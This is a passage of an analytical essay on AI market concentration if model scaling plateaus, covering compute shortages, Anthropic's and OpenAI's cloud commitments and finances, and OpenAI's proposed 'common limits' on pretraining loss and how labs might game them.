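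Korinek and Vipra call this downstream integration, and they also describe an upstream version. Google designs its own AI chips and trains on data from its own services. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while building competing models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this leverage to strangle OpenAI. Independent labs are trying to integrate too. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

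There is less evidence that customers are locked in. OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT never became much of a marketplace, and large companies usually demand the right to move their data before they sign. A reader of Narayanan and Kapur's essay adds that American hospitals may need models that run on their own premises, which would make it harder for a lab to lock in medical customers. Still, people do get attached to particular models. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users objected so loudly that the company brought it back.

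### It depends on what runs out

The balance between these forces depends on what causes the plateau. The table separates two kinds of compute limit, a shortage of chips and a shortage of money, because they have nearly opposite effects.

| What runs out | Could rivals match the leader's model? | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Mostly, since everyone has the same text | Owners of private data, and firms with many users | Labs with neither |
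| Chips or electricity | Only firms that have secured capacity | Chipmakers, cloud companies, labs with long contracts | New entrants, and customers who face high prices |
| Money for training | Slowly, because most budgets freeze together | Rich companies with other businesses, and buyers of cheap data centres | Labs with large debts or commitments |
| New methods | Yes if they can afford the compute | Firms with the most chips | Labs whose advantage was research |

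If text were the only limit on scaling, more firms would make general-purpose models, since anyone with a crawler and enough compute can collect text from the public web. That access has narrowed, however. Korinek and Vipra cite a survey in which 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers, so a newcomer would start with a poorer collection than firms that copied those sites years ago. Private data would also matter more, and Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI can all train on material from their own platforms. Businesses hold the most valuable specialist data and have so far been reluctant to let labs train on it, but Narayanan and Kapur point out that a lab needs only one willing customer in each industry to get started.

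A shortage of chips and electricity is the scaling limit most likely to concentrate the market. If two labs compete for 100 customers and each has enough chips to serve only 50, neither can gain by cutting its price, because it has no room for the extra customers, so both can charge well above cost. High prices would normally attract new firms, but they can't get chips either. xAI reached third place on the leaderboard within 17 months of its founding because it could buy what it needed. In a severe shortage, it couldn't have risen that quickly however much it spent.

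If investors stopped funding AI labs, scarce computing capacity would become cheap, and contracts for it that had looked like an advantage would become a burden. Companies that fund AI from other profits, such as Google and Microsoft, could continue and buy what other labs were forced to sell. The number of independent labs would probably fall, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their models.

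An end to new methods would help followers learn what the leader knows, but it would also remove their cheapest way of catching up. The leader would stop gaining new secrets and employees would carry the old ones to other companies, so after a few years everyone would know roughly the same things. But if the only savings came from chips improving 1.4-fold a year, the $1 billion training run would still cost about $510 million after two years, instead of $66 million. Bigger models would also still be somewhat better until loss reached its floor, so a firm with ten times the chips would keep a significant lead. Research talent would lose most of its value as a source of advantage, and capital would matter more.

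### Commitments that outlast the race

A plateau should save the labs a lot of money, since they could stop paying for ever-larger research programmes. Anthropic's research compute came to 60% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Without that spending, it could cut prices by 60% at the same sales volume and be no worse off. If prices fell all the way to running costs, however, they would drop by 85%, and the lost revenue would exceed the saving.

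The larger problem is that Anthropic can't simply stop spending. Kahn reports that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share-sale prospectus it filed on 26 October, lists at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, much of which the company owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion. Other counts range from the $441 billion in the headline of Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, to Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion.

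In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, about one dollar for every 44 it had committed to spend on cloud computing. Around 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave at short notice. The company has been offering discounts to those that sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum, which is the sort of lock-in Narayanan and Kapur describe.

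The table is a rough stress test. It assumes that revenue stays at its third-quarter 2026 rate, about $67 billion a year, and that Anthropic also uses the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it had on hand. It spreads the payments evenly over five or ten years, which is a guess. It leaves out salaries, taxes and all other costs except compute.

| Commitments | Paid over 5 years | Paid over 10 years |
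|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | $8 billion short | $328 billion left |
| $800 billion | $333 billion short | $3 billion left |

Only one of the four cases leaves enough money to run a company. If competition also halved prices and volumes stayed the same, that case would fall $8 billion short too. Anthropic could reduce the shortfall by renting out spare capacity, but in a general plateau other labs would be trying to do the same.

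None of this means that Anthropic was in trouble in 2026. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half, and its $80 billion paper loss came from revaluing notes as its share price rose. Its cash on hand would have covered more than three years of compute at the third quarter's rate, and the November share sale added to that cash. But Anthropic tells investors that it must expand its revenue rapidly to pay for its commitments, and it also warns, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time".

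Its plan for beating its rivals also depends on continued progress. On Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the prospectus claims the business will lose to its rivals if this fails. A plateau would threaten such a company more than one whose AI is an add-on to a search engine.

About $390 billion of Anthropic's cloud commitments are to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft, most of which sell AI models themselves. If Anthropic struggled to pay, it would be negotiating with competitors. They could not easily force a takeover, though. According to the prospectus, the co-founders' company has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, a separate trust can elect most of the board, and strategic partners' shares are mostly non-voting.

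OpenAI entered the same autumn in a weaker position. The Next Web reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion, so it would have to halve its costs of about $21 billion to break even on the same revenue. Its president had put compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Closing the gap through compute alone would mean cutting that by 87%, including much of the compute it uses to serve customers. Ending the training race would help OpenAI, but probably not enough for it to break even. Its advantage is that most of its revenue has long come from ChatGPT, and people don't switch from a familiar app as readily as programmers switch models.

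### A ceiling by agreement

Labs could also stop on purpose. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve in November 2026, he proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for instance by finding a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

The proposal could soon constrain training. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure. OpenAI already had an unreleased model at 0.732. If loss kept falling at METR's estimate of the recent pace, 0.156 a year, a model would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

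Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Lorica reports that Anthropic is concerned that labs would have an incentive to get more out of RL, which brings its own problems in making models behave as intended, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

Labs are also hard to compare because their tokenizers differ. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their average loss per token, so only one of two equally good models might breach a shared limit. Measuring the loss for a fixed amount of text solves this, as Ivanov did for open-weight models.

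Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, though they prefer others.

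Such a limit could let followers catch up with the leaders' pretraining, which would stay at a fixed level. Ivanov found that open-weight models kept about half their pace of improvement at a fixed loss. If the same share applied to the leading labs, their gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index would drop from 14 points a year to about 7. The best open-weight models have been gaining 13 points a year and were about 8 points behind in the spring of 2026. At that pace, they would draw level in about 16 months. The leading labs might slow down less, since Larsen and colleagues think that today's base models may be good enough for RL alone to take them a very long way.

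The leader's advantage could also grow in secret while public scores showed the gap closing. Labs would keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit stopped them from using, creating what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Suppose the limit lasts 18 months, a follower's methods improve threefold a year, and the leader progresses twice as fast. The follower would have saved up a 5-fold gain and the leader a 27-fold gain, so the leader would have a fivefold advantage when the limit ended. A firm outside the agreement could also get the unused methods through leaks or theft. To prevent this, Larsen and colleagues would limit research on pretraining methods as well.

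Sutton's theory suggests that incumbents might like a limit for a reason other than safety, because they would no longer have to outspend each other. After the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, tobacco companies saved money on advertising, and new brands found it harder to reach smokers. The limit Pachocki proposes would save the labs less than the ban saved tobacco companies, because spending on RL could keep rising. Agreements among competitors to hold back their products can break antitrust law, so the labs would probably need a government's approval.

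Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman has said he hopes the field can agree on common limits. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's prospectus as committing the company to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Each firm has good reason to wait for the others, since a lab that stopped alone would lose its place.

The same problem applies to countries. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and if their developers did not sign, they could reach the ceiling and pass it. They might take longer than the 16-month estimate implies, because part of their progress comes from distilling American models, and a leader that has slowed down gives them less to copy.
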